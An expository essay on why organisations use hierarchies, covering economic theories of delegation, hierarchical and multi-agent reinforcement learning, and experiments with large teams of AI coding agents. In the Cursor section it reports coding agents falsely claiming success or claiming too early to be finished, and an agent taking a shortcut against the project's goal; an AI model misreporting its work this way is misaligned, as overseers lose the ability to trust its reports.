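The driver has little reason to study routes if the supervisor is likely to overrule the result. If e equals 1 − E, the chance that the driver's choice will stand, then a supervisor who never looks into the matter saves the company £80. One who looks half the time saves only £70, because the driver puts in half the effort. One who looks 90% of the time saves about £91, but a supervisor with ten drivers can't look that often for all of them.

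The worst supervisor in this example is the one who interferes occasionally. Promising not to interfere may not help, because a supervisor who learns of a better route will want to impose it. According to Aghion and Tirole, giving the driver the formal right to choose makes the promise credible, but the company then always gets the driver's favourite route. Overloading the supervisor has a similar effect without transferring that right, and in their model the best organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded. Urgent decisions also shift real authority to subordinates, because the supervisor has no time to investigate.

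In their analysis, subordinates may also share less with a superior who has formal authority when the two sides' interests differ enough, since the superior could use the information to overrule them. The summary a coordinator receives may therefore be less complete. For example, a dispatcher who takes more decisions away from the drivers may end up knowing less about the streets.

### Rewarding what the firm can measure

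If drivers' goals differ from the firm's, the firm could use pay to align them. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows why this often backfires. Most jobs contain several tasks, and the firm can measure some of them much better than others. When the firm pays a bonus for the measured task, a worker who spends time on the others gives up bonus pay.

In the strongest version of their argument, the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks. Most people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage and split it sensibly unless they have a reason not to. Once the firm adds even a small bonus for the measured task, every hour spent on the other task costs the worker money, so the worker stops doing it. If the neglected task is essential, the firm does best to pay no bonus, however accurately it can measure the first task.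 Schools are the usual example, because bonuses based on test scores can draw teachers away from what the tests leave out.

Paying the parcel drivers a bonus for stops per hour would have led them to leave more "sorry we missed you" cards. Holmström and Milgrom propose either weakening the bonus or redesigning the jobs so that one person does the easily measured work for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary. The second remedy is a reason to divide work that doesn't depend on anyone's skill, but it creates a handover between the two people.

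### How real firms behave

Law firms are a natural place to look for Garicano's hierarchies, since partners handle the difficult questions and associates the routine ones. In *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, Garicano and Hubbard used confidential 1992 Census of Services data on thousands of American law offices. They found more lawyers working in hierarchies, and more associates per partner, in larger markets where lawyers specialise by field. This is what one would expect if hierarchies exist to make full use of knowledge that is expensive to acquire.

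Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, tested whether easier access to knowledge affects firms differently from easier communication. They combined survey data on who makes decisions in American and European manufacturing firms with data on the firms' technology. Software that gives plant managers information about stock, orders and costs was associated with more autonomy for plant managers and wider spans of control. Computer-aided design and manufacturing was associated with more autonomy for production workers and, again, wider spans of control. Internal data networks, which make it easier to refer a question upwards, were associated with less autonomy for both plant managers and production workers.

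Firms choose their own technology, so these patterns alone could not show whether technology shaped a firm's structure or the reverse. A firm that already trusted its plant managers might have bought them better software. The researchers therefore also compared firms by their distance from the place where the plant-management software originated, and by differences in telecommunication costs caused by regulation. These comparisons gave stronger results. Distance may affect a firm's structure in ways unrelated to the software, but a coincidence is less likely because two quite different comparisons agree.

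The Great Recession let economists compare centralised and decentralised firms under stress. A crisis could favour centralised firms, because headquarters can force through painful cuts that no plant manager would choose, or decentralised ones, because local conditions change so quickly that headquarters' information becomes outdated. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, used data on firms in ten OECD countries and on plants in the United States. In the industries that the crisis hit hardest, firms that had given their plant managers more power before it did better than centralised ones.

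The researchers measured decentralisation before the crisis, so the result cannot come from firms reorganising in response to it. It could still come from another quality that decentralised firms share, although the researchers checked several alternative explanations, including managers' fear of bankruptcy. The finding matches Van Zandt's theory, in which faster change favours local decisions. It does not support decentralisation everywhere, and the researchers expected decentralisation to be the wrong choice in many settings.

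### Do bosses create their own jobs?

All these theories explain hierarchy by what it adds to output, but the economist Stephen Marglin argued in *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974) that its main purpose was to give the boss a larger share. In Adam Smith's pin factory, one man draws the wire, another straightens it and a third cuts it, which Smith thought saved the time that workers lose in switching tasks. Marglin replied that a single family could save almost as much time by drawing wire for several days, then straightening it all, then cutting it all. In his view, dividing the steps among workers made the capitalist necessary, because workers who each knew only one step could not sell pins without someone to put the steps together. He also argued that early factories succeeded because owners could supervise and discipline the workers there, before machines gave factories a technical advantage.

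The historian David Landes answered in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986) that dividing the work did lower costs. An employer who splits a job into steps can hire cheap, unskilled labour for the easy ones, while a craftsman who makes the whole pin spends much of the day on work that anyone could do. Williamson also replied, in *The Organization of Work* (1980). He compared several ways of organising such a workshop and judged that those with a boss did comparatively well on practical matters such as moving materials between stages and assigning people to jobs.

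Landes's point is good, but it doesn't fully answer Marglin, because lower wages for unskilled workers save the employer money at someone else's expense. Garicano's model has the same ambiguity. It predicts that workers in a firm will know less than they would on their own, and less still when communication becomes easier. Marglin would predict the same for a different reason, so evidence that workers have lost skills cannot show which explanation is right.

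Studies of technology are somewhat better at telling the explanations apart. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found that bosses handed over decisions when information became easier to get, which would be odd if they wanted to keep workers dependent whatever it cost the firm. But efficient organisation can still produce unequal shares. Using a model without bullying or deception, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005) concluded in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* that organisation narrows wage differences among workers and widens income differences among the most skilled people. Marglin's question about who collects the gains therefore still stands, even though his history may be wrong in places.

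### Artificial intelligence and the middle of the firm

An AI assistant can answer questions that workers used to take to their supervisor. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced such an assistant to different people at different times. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced and less skilled, and customers asked for a manager less often. In Garicano's formula this is a rise in q. If q rose from 80% to 85% for the drivers, the same supervisor could serve 13 of them instead of ten. The study did not test whether the company widened its spans, and the assistant relied on an early language model, so its results are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

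*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) found a related change among open-source developers. It compared developers just above and just below the cut-off for free access to an AI coding assistant. Those with access shifted their activity from managing projects towards writing code, and worked more on their own. Managing a project includes reading other people's questions and contributions, the sort of work that takes up a supervisor's time in Garicano's model. But open-source developers can often choose what to work on, and an employed manager may not be able to stop managing so easily.

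*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a model of workers and specialists. In the model, if AI can work independently but only on basic problems, it takes over routine jobs and pushes people into solving exceptions, and firms become smaller and less decentralised. If it is advanced, it becomes the specialist, people move into routine work, and firms become larger and more decentralised. An AI that can only assist people benefits the least knowledgeable most, whereas one that works independently mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, though total output is higher.

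These predictions apply to an AI that supplies knowledge. An AI that reads and summarises reports for headquarters helps managers process information faster, which in the models of delay leads to larger and less decentralised hierarchies. One product can do both jobs in the same firm, so theory alone does not settle whether drivers will gain or lose discretion.

Fewer calls to the supervisor are also an ambiguous sign. Garicano's workers pass a problem up because they know they cannot solve it. A driver whose assistant is confident but mistaken may think the problem is solved and not call, and the supervisor will see what looks like a rise in q. Higher up, a manager who lacks the time or knowledge to check an AI's recommendation will usually approve it, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. Replacing that manager with a language model would not by itself remove the problem, since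 the model would also need independent information to do more than approve.

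## Managers and workers in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, the managers and workers can all be programs that start with no knowledge of the task or of one another. A reinforcement learner takes actions, receives a number called a *reward*, and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward over time. Its rule for choosing actions is called its *policy*.

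Suppose a robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. It has to stumble on the exit before it can learn anything about the route, then work out which of its several hundred moves helped. Researchers call these problems *exploration* and *credit assignment*, and they hoped a hierarchy of managers and workers would make both easier.

### Rewarding obedience

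*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) uses a hierarchy of managers to move a robot through a maze. The top manager is responsible for the whole maze, the managers below it for a quarter each, and so on down to single squares. A manager in the middle can order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the exit inside the current area, but only the lowest level moves the robot.

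Under a principle called *reward hiding*, a manager rewards a worker for obeying, whether or not the order was a good one. In a maze, a worker told to go east is rewarded for going east even if the exit lies to the west, and it gets nothing if it disobeys and reaches the exit. This lets the lower levels learn to get around the maze before any level knows where the exit is.

The other principle, *information hiding*, limits each manager to information at the scale of its own orders. A manager that chooses between quarters of the maze can observe which quarter the robot is in, but not which square. A worker cannot observe the order its manager received.

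On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, Dayan and Hinton compared this system with a *flat* learner, which has a single level that chooses every move. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong place. Later it learned the way to the exit much faster, because a single high-level order could send the robot to a distant part of the maze. When they moved the exit, the system was slow to give up on the old location but then explored efficiently with the skills it already had. In mazes of other sizes, the advantage seemed to come sooner when the task was more complex. Dayan and Hinton had hardly tuned the learning settings and warned that the comparison should be interpreted with care.

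The hierarchy also had drawbacks. The way the designers had divided the maze meant that in one square the robot tended to go north although south was better. Workers had to learn to carry out every order they might receive, including useless ones, so the method suits environments where the tasks change. Dayan and Hinton's more serious concern was that two situations could look the same to a manager but lead to different futures because of details hidden from it. The manager might then be unable to solve the problem at all.

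A feudal worker lacks information by design, whereas the driver never heard about the insulin because of a bad message. The worker's actions serve the collective goal only as long as its orders do. Like the employees in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem, it has no reason to attend to anything its reward leaves out.

### Why longer steps help

A manager that gives an order every T steps makes one decision for every T that its worker makes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a controller that acts every 0.03 seconds, or 1,000 times in half a minute. A manager that gives an order every 50 actions decides only 20 times in that period. In the simplest learning methods, each successful attempt carries information about the reward back by one decision. A learner without a manager may therefore need 1,000 successful attempts before the reward affects its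 first move, while a manager with competent workers may need only 20.

Longer steps also help exploration, because an untrained robot's random movements cancel out less when it changes direction less often. If the robot takes 900 steps of one metre, each in a random direction, it typically ends up about 30 metres from where it started. If it keeps each random direction for nine steps, it typically ends up about 90 metres away. In general, keeping each direction for T steps increases the typical distance after N one-metre steps from about √N to about √(NT) metres.

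### When the worker keeps changing

A manager's experience becomes outdated as its worker improves. For example, a manager might order a robot to go five metres north when the worker can hardly walk, so the robot ends up one metre to the east. The manager records that the order "five metres north" earned nothing. Once the worker can walk, the same order might take the robot to the exit, but the old record still shows it earning nothing. The manager could throw away old records, but then it would need much more practice, which is hard to get with a real robot.

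Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the records instead. In their method, called HIRO, the manager asks for a change g in the robot's position and posture, and the worker's reward at each step is

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

Here, s is the robot's state before the step, s′ is its state afterwards, and ‖ ‖ measures distance, so the worker gets a higher reward for moving closer to the target. Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the order in it with one that would probably make the current worker do what the old worker did. In the example, the new order might be "one metre east". The record then correctly shows where such an order leads.

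To choose the replacement, HIRO compares the recorded actions a_i with μ(s_i, g_i), the action that today's worker would take in state s_i under order g_i. It looks for the order that minimises

Σ_i ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g_i)‖²

Testing every possible order would take too long, so HIRO tests ten: the original order, an order for the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that second order.

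Nachum and colleagues tried HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. Over ten training runs, the best policies reached the end of a U-shaped corridor in 99% of attempts on average. The robot pushed a block out of the way to reach a target in 92%, and pushed a block into a chasm and crossed it in 66%. A learner without a hierarchy made almost no progress. Relabelling mattered less than the hierarchy, since HIRO often did quite well without it, but it made a significant difference on the block and chasm tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later confirmed on a U-shaped maze that relabelling speeds up learning. HIRO's relabelling also did better there than a version that treats the outcome as if it had been the order.

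Nachum and colleagues also tried letting the lower level settle first, as grid engineers probably would have. They trained the worker alone, then froze it while the manager learned. This version beat HIRO on a simple apple-gathering task but did worse on the harder routes, where the worker needed new movements as the robot reached new places. Timescale separation is therefore less useful in learning when the lower level's job keeps changing.

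### One manager and several workers

In Dayan and Hinton's maze, only one worker at each level is active at a time. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) gives one manager several workers that act simultaneously. In the main experiment, the manager can see which coloured landmark each worker should reach, but cannot move. The workers can move and see the landmarks, but do not know which one is theirs. The manager assigns each worker a landmark, and the worker is rewarded for getting closer to it, even if it is the wrong one. Only the manager's reward depends on the correct landmarks.

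Ahilan and Dayan compared this team with one trained with MADDPG, in which all the agents shared the task reward. Each MADDPG agent learns using a *critic*, a program that receives every agent's observations and actions during training. The rewards below are negative because they measure distance from the target, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Workers | Landmarks | Feudal team | MADDPG | Going to the middle of the landmarks |
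|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −18.95 |

With one worker and three landmarks, MADDPG performed as well as the feudal team and learned faster. With ten workers, it did slightly worse than a policy that moves every worker to the middle regardless of the messages.

The feudal team depended on a form of timescale separation. Ahilan and Dayan trained the workers before the manager began to learn, and made the manager repeat each message for eight steps in a 25-step episode. The early training helped, but the repetition mattered more. When the manager could change its message at every step, the team did only about as well as MADDPG, because an untrained manager kept changing its message before the workers could make progress.

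In another task, three workers had to cover three of six landmarks without colliding. The manager's reward depended only on the landmarks, while collisions directly reduced the workers' rewards. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, whose agents collided over four times as often. When one worker was faster than the others, the manager learned to send it to the farthest target.

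These comparisons gave the feudal team an advantage, because the MADDPG agents had to develop their own code, while Ahilan and Dayan decided in advance which landmark each feudal message stood for. They also assigned the roles by hand, and they acknowledge that their method needs an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. Their results are good evidence that a manager with a predefined set of messages helps, but weaker evidence that hierarchy alone does. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since extended the feudal approach to teams whose members also pass messages.

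### A coordinator that exists only in training

MADDPG's critics receive information about the whole team only during training. Designers can often supply this information because they train the agents in a simulator, where every observation is available, even if the agents must later act without communicating.

*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) uses the global view only during training. Each agent a learns to estimate a value Q_a for each of its possible actions from only what it has seen and done itself. A *mixing network* with access to the full situation combines these values into Q_tot, an estimate of the value to the whole team. The team receives a single reward, and the mixing network determines how errors in Q_tot should change each agent's values. After training, the agents no longer need this network, and each takes the action with its highest Q_a.

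This works only if the actions that look best individually are also the best combination. QMIX guarantees that they agree with Q_tot by imposing one rule:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_a ≥ 0, for every agent a

The team's estimated value, Q_tot, must never fall when one agent's own value rises. This rule lets ten agents with ten actions each find the combination with the highest Q_tot by comparing a hundred individual values instead of ten billion combinations. Mesarović, Macko and Takahara's condition for interaction balance was much the same, with costs in place of values.

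Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on battles in the computer game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each unit. QMIX learned faster and performed better than agents that learned independently, and better than a method that only adds up the agents' values. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer paper on QMIX, describes the mixing network as a manager that coordinates learning. Unlike the parcel company's dispatcher, the mixing network cannot become overloaded, but it also cannot send new instructions when something unexpected happens.

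### Two drivers and a piano

QMIX's rule can also prevent a team from finding its best plan. For example, two drivers delivering a piano can each lift, wait or drive on. The team receives a reward of 6 if both lift, −12 if only one lifts and the piano falls, and 0 if neither lifts.

| | Second driver lifts | Second driver waits | Second driver drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver lifts | 6 | −12 | −12 |
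| First driver waits | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| First driver drives on | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Lifting is a driver's best action if the other driver lifts, and the worst action otherwise. QMIX has to rank each driver's actions in the same order whatever the other driver does, so Q_tot cannot match this table. In an idealised version of the method, training finds the Q_tot that QMIX can represent with the smallest sum of squared errors over all nine outcomes.

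If lifting ranks highest, the estimate for lifting alone cannot be lower than the estimate for leaving the piano where it is. The closest fit gives 6 to lifting together and −6 to each of the other eight outcomes, so the total squared error is 8 × 6² = 288. If lifting ranks lowest, the estimate for lifting together cannot be higher than the estimate for lifting alone. The closest fit gives −8.4 to each of the five outcomes in which somebody lifts and 0 to each of the other four, so the total squared error is 14.4² + 4 × 3.6² = 259.2.

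No other ranking fits better, so both drivers learn not to lift. They earn 0 instead of 6, even though they share the same goal and training covered every outcome.

The table adapts an example from *QTRAN* (2019), in which the best outcome is worth 8 and a trained QMIX failed to find it. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same example and presents a fit that ranks the best outcome too low. But that fit has an error of 400, while one that ranks the best outcome highest has an error of 288. Minimizing the error exactly would therefore have solved the original example, so QMIX's failure on it may be due partly to imperfect training as well as to the rule. The table's version, with 6 in place of 8, still shows that the flaw is real.

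The 2020 paper also proposes fixing this by giving more weight to errors on promising combinations. If the other eight outcomes count a tenth as much as lifting together, ranking lifting highest gives an error of 28.8, while ranking it lowest gives an error above 90. The method identifies promising combinations by learning a second estimate of the team's value that doesn't have to satisfy the rule. The weighted method did well on a predator-and-prey task that ordinary QMIX could not solve.

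### Is hierarchy mostly a way to explore?

By 2019, hierarchical learners could solve robot tasks on which flat ones made almost no progress, but the reason was unclear. In theory, if a learner can see everything relevant to its situation, a flat policy that makes a new decision at every step can be as good as any hierarchy. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) used four tasks with the same kind of simulated robot to try to separate the possible advantages of hierarchy.

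In one experiment, a non-hierarchical "shadow" learner trained alongside HIRO, taking 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If HIRO succeeded because an order such as "five metres north" is easier to learn about than the forces on a robot's joints, the shadow should have struggled. It did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, as long as it learned from rewards added up over several steps. HIRO apparently helped mainly by providing useful experience.

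Nachum and colleagues then obtained similar experience without a manager. Their *Explore & Exploit* method switches at random between a flat learner that pursues the task reward and another that heads for random places. *Switching Ensemble* trains five flat learners on the same task reward and regularly picks one at random to control the robot. Each method matched the hierarchical learners on three of the four tasks. Both nearly always worked better when one learner kept control for several steps, which is consistent with the random-walk example.

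According to Nachum and colleagues, Jong and others had already identified exploration as a key benefit of hierarchy in 2008, in simpler tasks and with specially designed skills. The 2019 experiments covered only a few designs and did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks. The researchers also designed HIRO's manager to set its goals as positions on the floor, so some of its success at exploring may have come from human knowledge that position mattered. Switching Ensemble is the more convincing of the two alternatives because it did not need this information.

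### Hierarchical learning since 2025

Hierarchy can still help in *offline* reinforcement learning, where a program learns from recordings and cannot explore. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that offline learners scaled better on difficult tasks when they had to look fewer decisions ahead. Some of its methods did this by adding up rewards over several steps, which had also helped the flat learners in 2019, while others used a hierarchical policy. Exploration may still explain the 2019 results on robot tasks, but it does not explain the benefits of hierarchy in general. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, lists credit assignment and transfer to new situations as benefits alongside exploration.

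*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the sequence of decisions can also remove information a learner needs to identify the best policy. More recordings of the same kind would not restore that information. This result supports Dayan and Hinton's concern about details that a manager cannot see.

Researchers also use hierarchical reinforcement learning to train language models that act over many turns. Teams of language-model agents that get their roles from written prompts differ in that their hierarchy needs no training. In *HiPER* (2026), one model is both manager and worker. At each turn it decides whether to change the subgoal, then states the subgoal, then chooses an action, and the training method calculates credit separately for each. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a related method,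 ArCHer, which estimates the value of whole utterances and uses them to train the choice of individual *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.

The survey also describes work by Wang and colleagues, who found that language models trained with reinforcement learning first consolidate low-level procedures and then improve at planning. Dayan and Hinton's maze system learned in the same order. Wang and colleagues used their finding to concentrate training on the tokens that express a plan.

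A changing worker is still a problem for managers, and *SCOPE* (2025) addresses it by training the manager in a simulated world. A subgoal succeeds there only if the worker the designers will deploy could achieve it. Otherwise, the simulated state does not change. The manager therefore gains little from plans that only a better worker could carry out.

Language models can also generate the subgoals that Ahilan and Dayan had to choose by hand. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) uses a model to generate several ways to divide a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. It then trains an agent on each version and keeps the one that earns the highest average reward. This is a practical answer to Saltzer's warning that the right hierarchy is hard to find among many plausible wrong ones, but it requires a full training run for every candidate and cannot find a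 division that the model never generated.

HiPER and ArCHer both aim to improve credit assignment. Exploration may matter less for them because a language model starts with far more useful behaviors than an untrained robot. The shadow experiment could test this by training a flat language model on a hierarchical model's experience. If the flat model learned equally well, the hierarchy's main contribution would again be the experience it collects, and a simpler method might collect it just as well.

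## Hundreds of coding agents on one project

A written instruction is enough to make one language model a manager and another a worker, so a company can try different forms of organisation without retraining the models. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this with *coding agents*, programs in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop. It wanted to know how large a project the agents could handle without human help, and its main test was to build a web browser.

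Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, started with a single agent. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent lost track of what it was doing and often claimed success when it was far from finished. He then had an agent work out how the parts of the browser depended on each other, and started separate agents on the parts by hand. They got more done, but the results were not much better, because the agents could not communicate or comment on the project as a whole.

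### Twenty agents and one file

The next team had no manager, and all its agents had equal status. They shared a file that showed who was doing what, Lin explained in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Some agents failed to release the lock, and others changed the file without it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

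Only one agent can hold the lock at a time. If a task takes 50 minutes and the agent holds the lock for 20 of them, the team can finish at most one task every 20 minutes, which is the output of two and a half agents, however many join. If waiting for the lock explains the whole slowdown, Cursor's agents held it for between a third and a half of their working time.

Lin replaced the locks with *optimistic concurrency control*. Agents could now read the file at any time, but an agent's write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. If two agents read the same list and both claimed the same task, the faster one got it and the other had to read the list again.

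This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still preferred small, safe changes. None of them tackled the hard problems or took responsibility for making a whole feature work. Lin blamed the lack of hierarchy. He may be right, but he was also experimenting with the agents' prompts, which he thinks matter more than the models or the software that runs the agents.

### Planners and workers

Lin then gave the agents different jobs. In an early version, a planner wrote out the whole approach, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the team had to wait for its slowest worker, and agents that went in the wrong direction could not correct themselves until the next cycle.

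Lin next combined the planner and the executor in one agent that ran continuously, and dropped the judge. The new executor had to explore the code, plan, hand out tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was complete. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and claim too early that it had finished. Lin concluded that it had too many roles at once. A coordinator can evidently fail from having too many kinds of work, and not just from having too many calls to answer, like the parcel dispatcher.

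The final design divides up the planning too:

| Role | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Root planner | The user's full instructions, the current code, and reports on the tasks it created | Creates tasks and subplanners, but writes no code |
| Subplanner | One part of the goal, the current code, and reports on its own tasks | The same job for that part, with further subplanners if necessary |
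| Worker | One task and its own copy of the code | Completes the task and writes one report |

The root planner does not know who takes up its tasks, or whether anybody has. Workers do not talk to one another or to other planners. Each worker reports what it did, along with its doubts, discoveries and any departures from the task. A dispatcher who received such reports would hear about the one stuck van that the district average hides. Each report also prompts the planner to look at the latest code and plan again. Lin still listed this as unfinished work in January.

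Hundreds of agents organised this way wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. Lin's two accounts leave it unclear whether the system still included a judge. The agents shared the code through Git, a *version control system* that records every saved set of changes, called a *commit*, and detects conflicting changes. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview named after the browser, the independent researcher Simon Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, with about 300 on each machine. Cursor split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own hierarchy of agents. On the machine that Lin demonstrated, nine planners had 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 each.

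Lin told Willison that most commits caused no conflicts, because the planners divided the work into parts that hardly overlapped. This resembles Simon's weak links between groups, at least for edits to the same lines. Two changes can still be incompatible without touching the same line, and Git would not report a conflict.

### Why fresh starts help

A model's *context window* is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. After hours of work, an agent's window is full of error messages, file contents and abandoned ideas, and the original instruction is a tiny part of it. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) suggests that this is why single agents drift. They either concentrate on details and lose sight of the goal, or keep track of the goal and do the details badly. Separating planning from coding keeps low-level detail out of the planner's window and lets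 each worker use all of its window for one task.

In the system Lin described in January, each cycle also started fresh, with new agents that had the goal and the current code but not the old agents' mistaken assumptions. Findeisen's reservoir planners similarly began each round from measured water levels instead of relying on the last plan. Later versions of the coding system refreshed agents as they worked, by making them rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, summarise their work when the context window filled up, and read regular reminders of the goal.

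Fresh starts do not help much once the drift is in the code. An early version of the browser did not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, and its architecture could not be extended into a full browser. A new agent reading this code would have had little reason to think anything was wrong.

Lin blamed his own instructions for the architecture. Users could stop a run but not redirect it, so a badly worded instruction did damage until the run ended. For example, an instruction to implement web specifications led agents to work extensively on rarely used features. Asking planners for "many tasks" produced few, while asking for 20 to 100 led to noticeably more ambitious plans.

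### The integrator that Cursor removed

For a time, an *integrator* agent checked every change and resolved conflicts before it joined the shared code. Its purpose was to control quality with a view of the whole project. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, a queue soon formed. At the system's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, an integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each. Lin tried different prompts and then removed the role, since the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

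He also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single mistyped name could halt the whole system, because many agents abandoned their tasks to fix it and interfered with one another's repairs. Lin instead allowed small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. He reported that the error rate stayed small and constant, and suggested a clean-up pass before any release.

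A small, constant error rate can leave a program broken nearly all the time. If the code contained five unrelated errors on average, the chance that it had none at a given moment would be less than 1%. A human team might accept this during a week of rapid construction, but the clean-up pass is then essential.

### What outsiders found in the browser

Two days after Lin's January post, a developer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to build the browser had stopped with 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits that the developer checked could be compiled into a working program without errors. Cursor had also merged changes that failed its automatic checks and not published a version that others could use to reproduce its demonstration.

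Cursor soon fixed this. Willison (2026) reported on 19 January, in a note that shares the title of Lin's post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that the project now had build instructions and that they worked on his Mac. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from a huge plus sign near the search button. Willison was impressed, and took the obvious faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

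The claim that they had built the browser "from scratch" was still too strong. A forum commenter, nindalf, found that the browser relied on parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, and linked to QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen these components and that he had never specified which parts they should write themselves. One agent had added QuickJS rather than wait for others to finish writing a JavaScript engine, which was sensible for its own task but bad for the collective goal. In a later run, Lin listed the components that agents must not use, which he says corrected the problem.

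Specialists were harsher about the design. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Software Improvement Group, which rates software, gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The maintainability score was in the bottom 5% of the systems the group measures. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, said the design could never support a real web engine. Commenting on a forum as polyglotfacto, he objected to how the code handled redrawing a page, which the web standard covers explicitly. The agents had copies of the standards and often cited them in their code, but Terzian argued that turning a standard into a working design takes human judgement.

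The amount of code is not good evidence of success either. Cursor's chief executive spoke of more than three million lines, but Buntz found that a count of 3.16 million included other people's code, test files, agents' notes and generated documentation. If the Software Improvement Group rated all of those lines, its scores partly reflect code the agents did not write. In *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* (2026), a report from The Register, the engineer Oliver Medhurst pointed out that the browser projects Servo and Ladybird do much more with about a million lines each.

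Cursor did not claim that the browser was ready for use. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, said he would not delete Chrome for it. Lin later wrote, fairly, that the browser had succeeded as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. It is unclear how much the hierarchy contributed, because Cursor changed the prompts, the instructions and sometimes the models along with the organisation, and did not publish a controlled comparison of its designs. The experiments show that a hierarchy of hundreds of agents can keep working for a week, but they do not show that a hierarchy was necessary.

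### A lead agent for research

Several months earlier, Anthropic had compared a smaller team with a single agent. Its article *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts and sends subagents, usually three to five at once, to search the web for answers. The lead agent then combines their findings or orders more searches. It saves its plan outside its context window so that the plan survives when the window overflows.

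The team, with Claude Opus 4 as leader and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test. It did best on questions with many independent parts. For example, it listed the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

The team also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Single agents typically used about four times as many as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results, so much of the team's advantage may come from using more tokens. Anthropic regards this as a reason to use teams, since separate context windows let a system use more tokens than one agent could use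 well. Separating the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra tokens requires experiments in which every arrangement can use the same number of tokens.

Delegation was difficult to get right. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers instructed the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on sources and clear limits. Early versions also created as many as fifty subagents for simple questions, so the engineers wrote rules for matching the number of subagents to the task.

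The lead agent could not redirect subagents once they had started, and one slow search could hold up the whole system, as the slowest worker did in Cursor's early hierarchy. Anthropic also warned in 2025 that most coding tasks had fewer independent parts than research, and that agents were not yet good at delegating in real time. That warning seems outdated for very large projects after Cursor's experiments, though the browser's quality suggests that Anthropic was partly right about dependencies.

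### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a C compiler without a lead agent. A C compiler translates code written in the language C into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

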